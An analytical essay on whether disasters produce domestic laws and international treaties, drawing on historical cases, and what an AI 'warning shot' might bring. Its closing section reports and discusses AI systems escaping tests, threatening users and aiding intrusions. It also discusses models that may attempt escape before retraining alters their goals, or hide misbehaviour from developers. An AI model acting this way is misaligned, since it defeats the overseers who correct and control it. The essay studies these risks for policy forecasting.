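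People also dread earthquakes more than hurricanes because nobody can predict an earthquake, whereas a hurricane warning gives people time to leave. Large earthquakes kept hitting the same state, while damaging hurricanes were scattered. Engineers can strengthen buildings without much opposition, but reducing hurricane damage often means telling people where they may not build. AI has a growing community of experts, but the strictest proposals for controlling it are more like those hurricane measures, since they would tell companies what they may not build.

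This evidence is weakest on whether the events caused the laws. Birkland names the 1964 Alaska earthquake among the causes of the national earthquake law of 1977. A causal claim that allows a gap of thirteen years is hard to disprove, because some earthquake will nearly always have happened in that time. Some of the laws might also have passed without the events.

### Eighty-five countries

A better test has to include disasters that led to no policy change. The largest such comparison is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021). It uses scores from the Hyogo Framework, an international plan adopted in 2005, under which governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities such as early warning and emergency preparation.

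The researchers calculated the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, for 85 countries. They compared these changes with the natural hazards each country suffered in 2007–2011, counting events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They measured each of these against the country's own past, since a flood that is routine in one country may be a shock in another.

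About three quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters generally improved no more than the rest. The correlation between unusual disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative. Adjusting for income, starting scores and type of hazard hardly changed it, nor did comparing the disasters with a longer or shorter past period.

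Individual countries differed widely. Chile's economic losses were about 5.5 times their 30-year average, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise in the study. Japan's losses, which included those from the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were 3.4 times their average, yet it reported no change.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that a big enough disaster will produce reform by itself. But the study could easily have missed some real responses. Governments graded themselves, and a country that already had good policies had less room to improve, although there was no sign that starting scores affected the result. A single important reform could also have little effect on a country's average. If a country went from 2 to 5 on one activity and stayed the same on the other 21, its overall score would rise by only about 0.14.

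The study's timing may matter more. The starting scores came from the same years as the disasters. If a government had responded to an earthquake in 2008 as quickly as Congress responded to the thalidomide story, its new law would have counted towards the starting score, and the study would show little or no change. The study also ends in 2015, so it misses slow responses to the later disasters.

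This study is easier to reconcile with Birkland's work if we separate attention from policy. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated discussion in their field, whereas Nohrstedt and his colleagues measured what governments said they had done. An event can easily change discussion without changing policy, as school shootings in the United States repeatedly have.

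### Why similar events have different results

Organised advocates help because they keep working after news coverage fades. The American earthquake experts could use each new disaster to ask for the next item on their list. But Birkland found that groups often try to limit attention to an issue after an event, as well as to expand it. An industry that expects new rules will usually have more lawyers for this work than the victims do.

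The effect of having the victims in one place is less obvious. Downs thought that public interest fades partly because most people aren't suffering from the problem. But neighbours who have suffered the same harm can organise, and their representatives can't easily ignore them. Concentrated harm is probably better at producing state or local laws than at holding national attention. An AI failure that ruined one town might lead to more legislation than one that cost every American ten dollars.

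Blame matters too, and the people involved compete to assign it. Birkland's slides list several explanations for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, including an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. After a fatal crash, the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor. Blame was simpler to assign in the thalidomide case, which had an obvious villain and a hero, Kelsey, who worked for the government. After an AI accident, the company that trained the model could blame the company that deployed it, and both could blame the user.

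A ready proposal saves time, which matters because other news will soon compete for attention. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found in a 2007 paper that the US government was less likely to send relief after foreign disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, even though the Games didn't reduce the victims' needs. The same AI accident could likewise get a weaker response if it happened in a week with other major news.

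### What a forecaster can take from this

These theories are more useful for estimating what would follow an accident than for predicting when one will happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of an AI accident serious enough to dominate the news for a month. After such an accident, the chance of a new law might be 40% if a bill already has sponsors and has passed a committee, but 5% if nobody has written one. The yearly chance of an accident followed by a law is then 8% with the bill and 1% without it. These numbers are invented, but the theories give reasons to expect a large gap between the two cases, and a forecaster can check today whether such a bill exists.

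Unfinished bills in the US Congress expire at the end of each two-year term, so a disaster in the last autumn of a term leaves much less time to pass a bill than the same disaster in the first spring. The timing matters less if the bill is already nearly finished, as Kefauver's was.

Attention to an event often fades before governments legislate, but some laws pass anyway. Congress took nearly 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill to pass the Oil Pollution Act, and Florida's hurricane programme took seven years. A forecast that "a major AI accident will lead to new legislation" may therefore prove false with a six-month deadline but true with a five-year one. Delay may also change the law's content, because specialists and the affected companies have more influence over the details once most of the public has moved on. The law may be better designed than one written in a panic, or much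 weaker than the public wanted just after the event.

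## When disasters and discoveries have led to international agreements

A treaty, unlike a national law, needs the consent of governments that may distrust one another. After a disaster, one of those governments may have caused it, or may profit from the activity that led to it.

The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics, compared several historical cases to see when a warning event leads to an international agreement. It concluded that five conditions seem to help:

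- Institutional capacity: an established body can draft an agreement and has the standing to bring hostile governments together.
- Clear attribution: the evidence leaves little doubt about what caused the harm.
- Harm across borders: several countries suffer directly, so they all have a stake.
- Political alignment: the governments that matter have compatible interests.
- Available solutions: someone has already worked out a technical or legal remedy.

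Attribution and harm across borders depend mostly on the event itself. Governments can work on the other three in advance.

The table gives the number of months from the event to the day states adopted or signed an agreement, which can be years before the agreement takes effect.

| Event | Harm across borders | Existing institution | Ready solution | Rivals' interests | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
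| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | No, but an obvious threat to all | United Nations, founded that October | An American plan, from 1946 | Opposed | No agreement | None |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | No, but narrowly avoided | Disarmament talks in Geneva | Drafts of a test ban | Both feared an accidental war | Hotline and partial test ban | 8 and 9 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | No | International Atomic Energy Agency | Domestic reforms | Little at stake | No treaty | None |
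| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | Potentially everywhere | UN Environment Programme | Partly | Opposed, then closer | Montreal Protocol | 28 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Yes, across Europe | International Atomic Energy Agency | Voluntary guidelines | Both blocs wanted warning | Two binding conventions | 5 |
| SARS, March 2003 | Yes | World Health Organization | A revision already under way | Most wanted warning | Binding health regulations | 26 |
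| Fukushima, March 2011 | Slight | International Atomic Energy Agency | Proposals for stricter rules | Divided over new duties | Non-binding Action Plan | 6 |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Yes, nearly everywhere | World Health Organization | No agreed one | Divided | Pandemic agreement, not yet open for signature | 64 |

### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time. But officials contradicted one another, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

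The United States made many domestic reforms after the Three Mile Island accident. President Carter appointed a commission, whose report led the national regulator to change operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. Utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, when growth in demand for electricity slowed, although people often blame the accident for the end of reactor building in America.

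Other countries took an interest in the accident but did not seek a treaty. France and the Netherlands sent observers, Germans demonstrated, and nuclear power became an even bigger issue in Swedish politics. According to The Option Space, no treaty followed because the accident caused no harm abroad. It had exposed failures that the United States could fix alone, and had not revealed a gap in international law.

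The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, published guidelines on emergency help between countries in 1984 and guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985. Governments weren't ready to make them binding.

They became ready the following year, after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Fallout spread as far as Scandinavia and Germany and damaged farming. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people.

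On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system for early warning of nuclear accidents. Government experts drafted two conventions in Vienna that summer in under four weeks, starting from the IAEA's guidelines. They finished before Soviet scientists gave a full account of the Chernobyl accident in late August. States adopted both conventions on 26 September. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect a month later, thirty days after three states had agreed to be bound by it.

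The Option Space attributes much of this speed to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, and both blocs trusted the agency's experts. The Soviet Union might not have attended a conference called by Western governments, and Western governments might not have trusted one called in Moscow. This explanation is plausible but can't be tested. The guidelines probably mattered as much as the agency, because they gave the experts a text to edit.

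Countries also agreed quickly in part because the conventions require little of them. A state must report an accident's time, place and nature if radioactive material may reach another country in amounts that matter for safety. This duty would probably not have covered the Three Mile Island accident. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a state asked for help decides whether it can give any. Countries did not agree on rules for running their reactors until 1994, and those rules rely mainly on governments reviewing one another's reports.

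The accident at Fukushima in Japan, in March 2011, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The cause was clearly an earthquake and tsunami, and the IAEA was already in place. Within about six months, its members endorsed a non-binding Action Plan. Most of the radioactive material had blown out over the Pacific, and conventions on warning and assistance already existed, so the obvious next step was stricter rules for reactors. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to introduce such rules, but in 2015 governments failed to agree on it and adopted a declaration instead.

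### The ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. A year earlier, other scientists had written that the presence of these gases in the air posed "no conceivable hazard", according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*.

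The public lost interest after the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, but specialists remained interested. The UN Environment Programme kept governments talking, and in March 1985 they agreed on the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, many people were disappointed that it contained no controls. The governments did agree to resume talks on controls, aiming to finish within two years.

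In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Accounts differ on whether the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, a scientific paper, says in passing that the hole "led to the rapid adoption" of the Protocol, and IISD's account is similar. But Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly. It did not fit their models, and it might have had a natural cause. Measurements over the populated middle latitudes showed no significant loss of ozone.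 He described the Protocol as preventive action, unlike earlier environmental agreements, which had responded to harm.

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, found everything in the written record consistent with the claim that negotiators did not consider the ozone hole. An Antarctic expedition was measuring its chemistry while they met in Montreal, but did not announce its first results until two weeks after they signed.

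But the delegates had seen NASA's brightly coloured satellite maps, in which the loss of ozone looked like a hole the size of a continent. Newspapers printed the maps from late 1985, and Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international assessment of the ozone layer, showed them to delegates informally. One delegate later told the sociologist Rainer Grundmann that it was like evidence a judge orders jurors to ignore after they have heard it. Watson thought the maps had particularly affected the Europeans.

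These accounts are compatible. Official records show which arguments delegates used but not what frightened them. People gave these interviews years later, when everyone knew that CFCs had caused the hole, and may have exaggerated its effect on them. Two months before the hole became public, governments had already agreed to negotiate, so it can't have started the negotiations. It may well have made some delegates accept stricter limits, but the evidence doesn't show how much stricter.

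The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls on CFCs, and Benedick recalls finding an official European negotiating instruction typed on the letterhead of a French chemical company. An Indian diplomat told him ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem". American industry dropped its opposition earlier, in September 1986, when an alliance of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls three months before formal talks opened.

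Sources disagree about how ready the solution was. The Option Space says that the American manufacturer DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives. Benedick says that some of the treaty's targets were beyond the best technology of the time, and that the race for substitutes began after the signing. DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes would take about five years and would need regulation to create a market for them. So the companies had not yet solved the problem, but they had good reason to think that they could.

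The ozone hole's effect on the treaty is much clearer after 1987. In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs had caused the hole, and that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither the hole nor the wider thinning. In 1990 governments strengthened the Protocol by adding a fund for poorer countries and a complete phase-out of the main CFCs. It eventually covered more than 90 chemicals, up from eight. This suggests that a warning event may do more to strengthen an existing treaty than to bring about a new one.

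### A small epidemic and a large one

Two disease outbreaks suggest that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how quickly governments will agree. SARS, a respiratory disease, spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it. In May 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted revised International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

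The Option Space counts the revision of the International Health Regulations after SARS as less than a new binding treaty, because it changed an existing framework. But the regulations bind nearly every country, so SARS still seems to count as a disaster that led to an international agreement. The WHO's members had asked for the revision in 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish it.

COVID-19 killed around seven million people, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025). Governments took almost two years to open formal talks on a pandemic agreement, which began in December 2021 and ran to 13 rounds. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, and the country took no part in the final negotiations. A committee of the World Health Assembly approved the text that May by 124 votes to none, with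 11 abstentions. The full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

The WHO pandemic agreement does not yet bind any country. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) explains that countries can sign it only after they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them, and that it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The annex was still unfinished in mid-November 2026 after nine meetings, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators now hope to finish it by May 2027, more than seven years after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

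The Option Space attributes part of the difficulty to uncertainty about a disaster's source. The source of Chernobyl's fallout was clear, but governments still argue about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. That dispute damaged relations between the United States and China, but resolving it would not settle the disagreement that has held up the annex. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, countries disagree about what poorer countries should get in return for samples and genetic data. Poorer countries want some assurance of access to the resulting vaccines, while richer countries want users of the data to remain anonymous, which would make such an assurance very hard to enforce.

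SARS and COVID-19 both did harm across borders, and both led to agreements through the World Health Organization. But the 2005 regulations that followed SARS mainly called for governments to share information, while the pandemic agreement that followed COVID-19 also calls for them to share medicines and technology with commercial value.

### Rivals and the bomb

Hiroshima is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that a vivid enough demonstration will bring governments together. On 6 August 1945 one American bomb destroyed the city, and another hit Nagasaki three days later. In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly created a commission to deal with atomic energy.

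That June, Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented the American plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mining. It would have inspectors, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

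Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto or to accept inspection on that scale. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never carried out because it could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

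Historians disagree about whether either government seriously wanted an agreement. Even if both did, the order of the steps would have been a problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

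There was almost no doubt about what had caused the destruction at Hiroshima, and there was both an institution and a detailed proposal. But governments were not politically aligned, and the bombing may have made alignment harder to achieve. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up work on a Soviet bomb, because seeing how terrible the weapon was had convinced him that he needed one.

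The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was followed by two agreements within a year. For thirteen days the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water.

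The Cuban Missile Crisis probably helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and many people were already alarmed about fallout from tests. The treaty also did not ban underground testing, and both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

The Option Space suggests that the measures of 1963 helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreement to limit strategic arms in 1972. This may be partly right, since negotiators who have concluded one agreement know how to begin another. But the UN General Assembly had already called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, before the Cuban Missile Crisis.

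### Agreements before anything went wrong

In December 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each of them inspect the others' stations at any time. The twelve had recently cooperated there during an international year of scientific research. They reached agreement despite their territorial disputes by leaving the claims unsettled.

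The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, nine years after the first satellite, Sputnik. It forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. Governments had seen a small example of the danger in July 1962, when an American nuclear test high above the Pacific, Starfish Prime, damaged several satellites and put out streetlights in Hawaii.

So even bitter rivals can reach an agreement without a disaster. It helped that these treaties required them to give up so little. Neither superpower had a valuable base in Antarctica, and missiles on the ground or in submarines were more useful than missiles in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't ban missiles that only pass through space on the way to their targets. It is easier to give up a weapon that nobody has found a good use for, and governments had to act before anyone found one.

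### The *Titanic* and Bhopal

The Option Space drew its conditions from a handful of cases, so they should fit those cases fairly well. Applying them to other events is a better test.

The British liner *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912 after hitting an iceberg, and about 1,500 people died. Four of the conditions were present. The cause was clear, the dead came from many countries, and the remedies were obvious: more lifeboats, a constant radio watch and ice patrols. Interests were also compatible, because no shipping company would be at a disadvantage from carrying extra lifeboats if its rivals had to carry them too. The missing condition was an institution, as no international body was responsible for safety at sea.

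Britain called a conference, which thirteen countries attended. In January 1914, 21 months after the Titanic sank, they agreed on a convention covering all of those remedies. Britain and Germany both signed it, though they were at war by August. The war kept the convention from taking effect as planned, although the ice patrols went ahead. Countries agreed on a new version in 1929.

An institution therefore seems to speed up agreement, but agreement is possible without one. In one of The Option Space's own examples, governments tired of the usual UN disarmament forum negotiated a treaty banning landmines outside it in the 1990s, which took 14 months. An existing forum did save time after the Titanic sank. A conference on radio was already due to meet in London in June 1912, and it agreed on new rules for ships' radios within three months of the sinking.

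The leak at Bhopal in India met only some of the conditions. In December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide and killed thousands of people, far more than died immediately at Chernobyl. International bodies for labour and the environment existed, and engineers knew how to store such chemicals more safely. But nearly all the victims lived in one city, and the company blamed a saboteur. The International Labour Organization did not adopt a convention on preventing major industrial accidents until 1993, and few countries have ratified it.

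The weak response to Bhopal fits the conditions well, particularly the one about harm across borders. But more than one condition was missing, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. Perhaps governments would have done just as little if the gas had drifted into a neighbouring country as poor as India.

### What so few cases can show

Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, but the table above has only eight events, and several share the same pattern. That is too little data to reliably separate the effect of clear attribution from that of harm across borders, especially as Chernobyl had both and Three Mile Island's cause was hardly in doubt. The Option Space says its conditions "overlap messily" and calls the result a rough map rather than a predictive model.

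Writers on AI also often cite the same historical cases. The Option Space chose its cases partly because they often come up in discussions of AI governance. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a set of course readings, also draws on nuclear arms control and environmental agreements. The Option Space includes failures as well as successes, but a disaster that led to a treaty is still much more likely to be remembered in this context than one that led to nothing.

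Suppose there were 50 comparable disasters in the last century and 5 of them, or 10%, led to a treaty. If a researcher has heard of all 5 successes but only 5 of the 45 failures, the rate in her sample is 50%. The real numbers are unknown because nobody seems to have listed disasters by size and then checked whether each one led to a treaty. Nohrstedt and his colleagues took this approach to natural hazards and domestic policy.

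Political alignment, like a policy window, is easiest to recognise afterwards. In early 1986, few people would have said the Cold War blocs were aligned on nuclear safety. To test this condition properly, researchers would have to judge governments' interests from documents written before the outcome was known.

The delays are also less precise than they look, because they depend on the starting date chosen. The Chernobyl conventions came five months after the explosion, but seven and a half years after Three Mile Island, which had prompted the guidelines they were based on. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the report of the ozone hole and 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The partial test ban came nine months after the Cuban crisis and nearly five years after talks began. In each case, some agreement might have come without the event, but later or in a weaker form.

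### Giving warning and giving up an advantage

Agreements that followed quickly mostly committed governments to communicating. The hotline, the Chernobyl conventions and the health regulations of 2005 all did this, and so would the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Warning a rival about an accident may be embarrassing, but it rarely weakens a country, and the country may need a warning itself next time.

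*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) studied agreements under which countries tell each other before they launch a missile, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. It found that the modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries had lasted. The United States and Russia now have no arms control between them for the first time since 1972. But when Russia suspended its last treaty limiting strategic weapons, in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

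States have also agreed to limit things they valued. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let inspectors watch. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans an entire class of weapon. But the missile talks had taken six years, including a long breakdown, and the chemical weapons talks more than ten. Of the responses to disasters and discoveries in the table, the partial test ban comes closest to a quick limit on something that rivals valued, but it came after years of talks and let them continue testing underground. A forecast of a strict agreement within a year of an accident, with no negotiations already under way, has no precedent among these cases.

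## Whether an AI warning shot would bring agreement

The history of treaties can't settle what an AI warning shot would do. An AI system may be able to hide its faults from inspectors, which a nuclear reactor can't do, and developing AI may give a country a military lead, which thinning the ozone layer doesn't. People who expect a warning shot to bring governments together rely on four claims: the event comes early enough, people recognise it and trace it to AI, governments respond seriously, and their response makes the world safer.

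### Would it come in time?

If an AI system turns against its operators, it will probably try before it has the skill to do it well. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that a model could act early because companies often retrain and replace their models. A model that has goals of its own and expects the next round of training to change them may prefer a poor chance of escape now to no chance later. The post concedes that a model might prefer to wait if it is confident of passing its goals on to its successor.

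The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that AI abilities would grow continuously and noticeably over years, giving people time to demonstrate failures and study them. He contrasted this with a scenario Yudkowsky described in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which a small team in a basement builds an AI that can reprogram itself and that surpasses everyone else within weeks or hours. The basement setting, at least, looks dated, because the leading models now come from large companies with enormous data centres.

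The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, argues that only systems too weak to defeat humanity would fail visibly. Harm also doesn't grow in proportion to ability. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. When a model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. That might remove the misbehaviour they can see and leave some that they can't.

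Suppose each new generation of models has a 20% chance of a visible but survivable failure. The chance of at least one over five generations is then about 67%. If models from the third generation onwards learn to hide their misbehaviour, only the first two can give a warning, and the chance drops to 36%. These figures are invented, but they show how the two sides can agree that today's models fail in public and still disagree about how many more warnings to expect. The incidents of 2026 support Barnett on the weaker systems. If the incidents later stopped, it would be hard to tell whether AI had become safer or better at hiding its misbehaviour.

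A warning can also come too late for governments to act on, even if it comes before any catastrophe. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026; not the Barnett of the 2023 argument) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Powerful chips could spread to too many places, better algorithms could reduce the need for them, or someone could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett thinks we may not be able to tell when we have reached the point of no return, and recommends acting well before it. The machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger similarly argues that a pause in development would not stop an AI that had already escaped from improving itself, unless somebody could track down or contain every copy.

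### Would people recognise it?

The essayist Gwern thinks it is a mistake to wait for a warning shot, because the term describes "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Most people found this funny because it couldn't carry out the threats, and Microsoft adjusted the chatbot. Gwern compares this to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. We laugh at the child because we know nearly all such children grow up into normal adults, but we have no such assurance about AI.

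Near misses can even make people less careful. Investigators of a plane crash or a factory explosion often find that similar faults had happened before, and that staff had decided the faults were tolerable because nothing bad followed. Someone who hears that a company caught an AI trying to escape could conclude that AI is dangerous, but could also conclude that the company's safeguards work.

An AI incident that kills people is harder to laugh at, but its cause may still be unclear. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, describes a hypothetical case in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. An AI that runs the machines in intensive-care units decides that the patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find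 the true cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Some people then debate whether doctors should have kept those patients alive at all.

It would be even harder to show that AI had contributed to a pandemic. Suppose someone uses an AI model to help make a virus more contagious, and the virus kills ten million people. Investigators would have to show that a person made the virus, find out who, and then establish that the AI's help made a difference. They have not agreed on whether a person made the virus that causes COVID-19. The virus might also look the same whether its maker got advice from a chatbot or a professor.

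The best evidence would be a record of the conversations, but the company might have deleted it. Companies tend to keep conversations that their systems flag as dangerous, but a system that failed to block these might well have failed to flag them too. The user could also have spread the questions over several accounts, or run a freely available model on a private computer, where no company keeps a record. A company that did find the conversations would have to hand over evidence against itself.

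The pandemic would occupy officials and scientists who might otherwise work on an AI agreement. AI companies could go on training models, and governments would want those models to help with vaccines. So even if everyone accepted that AI had contributed to the outbreak, governments might be less able to restrain AI than before. The states involved would also have to accept the same account of the cause, one of the conditions that favoured agreement in the historical cases. If American investigators said the culprit had used a Chinese model, Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to reject their findings.

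An AI-run cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI, because it may leave logs and work faster than people can. It is less clear how much people outside the security world would care. In 2015, hackers cut the electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people elsewhere remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. The public seems to notice disruption to ordinary life more than technical skill.

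Who announces an incident may also affect how much attention it gets. In July 2026, people noticed when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few months earlier, an attacker had used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, and hardly anyone had paid attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that this was partly because OpenAI itself had stressed the importance of the Hugging Face attack, while the details of the Mexican one came from little-known security firms. That is plausible, but the July attack was also a more striking story because no human hacker was involved, so we can't tell how much the announcement added.

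People who noticed the July attack still disagreed about what it meant. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. A writer at Lawfare accepted that something real had happened but saw OpenAI's response as "criti-hype", a term for warnings about a technology that also advertise its power. National security officials and AI researchers may also react to different events. A researcher might be horrified that a model had tried to copy itself to an outside server. An official might see only an odd problem that the company had fixed, and worry much more about a model that could design a new weapon.

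### Would governments respond seriously?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that governments and the public had already begun to respond, while AI was still fairly harmless. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, the US Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had signed a public statement about extinction. Barnett concluded that society would give AI "something approaching both the attention and diligence it deserves", and he expected rules to become stricter as AI became more powerful. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035.

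Schubert, who coined the term "sleepwalk bias", argued against stories in which humanity fails to respond to the dangers of AI. In one of them, a virus made with AI kills about a thousand people, and the news fades as quickly as news of an oil spill. Schubert found that implausible because people understand oil spills and don't expect one to be followed by ever larger ones. Harm from AI would come from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year.

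President Trump revoked one of Barnett's examples, Biden's order, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. This shows that early action may not last, though it doesn't refute a forecast that runs to 2035.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, expected much less from a warning shot. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he recalled advising people in the effective altruism movement in early 2021 to do everything they could to improve policy on biological risks, which he called a practice run for AI. He argued that if they couldn't get the world to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, right after a pandemic, they wouldn't get agreement on AI either.

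Soares thought the virus case should have been ridiculously easy compared with AI, which has enormous commercial forces behind it and where the argument for catastrophe is more abstract. He said the pressure to continue the virus work came from half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool, and that governments often paid for it. Yet by October 2022 he judged that the effort on viruses had achieved almost nothing. A reader added that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending plan.

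His test case has since become more complicated. The United States had paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014, before COVID-19, after a controversy over influenza research. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and required an assessment of risks and benefits instead, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021). President Trump took the next large step with an executive order in 2025. In *Caring, the problem within*, a column for a group that campaigns on the subject, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson writes that progress took 13 years and came from a very unexpected source. He notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed.

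So the American government acted once without a pandemic and once five years after one had begun. Soares was too pessimistic about what a single government might eventually do, but so far he has been right about coordination between governments, which an AI treaty would need.

Soares considered two replies. One was that AI might need only small or imprecise help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. The other was that advisers who take such risks seriously would be more senior by the next crisis. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that good advisers make much difference. He wanted anyone who relied on it to explain why such advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

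Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that governments are large and odd enough to fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He added that COVID-19 was only one example, and suggested that perhaps a 10% hope remained. Another reader pointed out that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than banning a few virus experiments would be. But both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and could pressure them. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. AGI doesn't meet that condition, because many companies and governments badly want it.

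Two other readers who work on AI safety, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, thought Soares was focusing on the wrong response. They hoped mainly that a warning shot would change what AI companies do. A company can move staff to safety research without waiting for a treaty. This is a reasonable hope for safety, but it gives little reason to forecast an agreement between states. Changes at companies could even weaken the case for an agreement if the companies appeared to have dealt with the problem.

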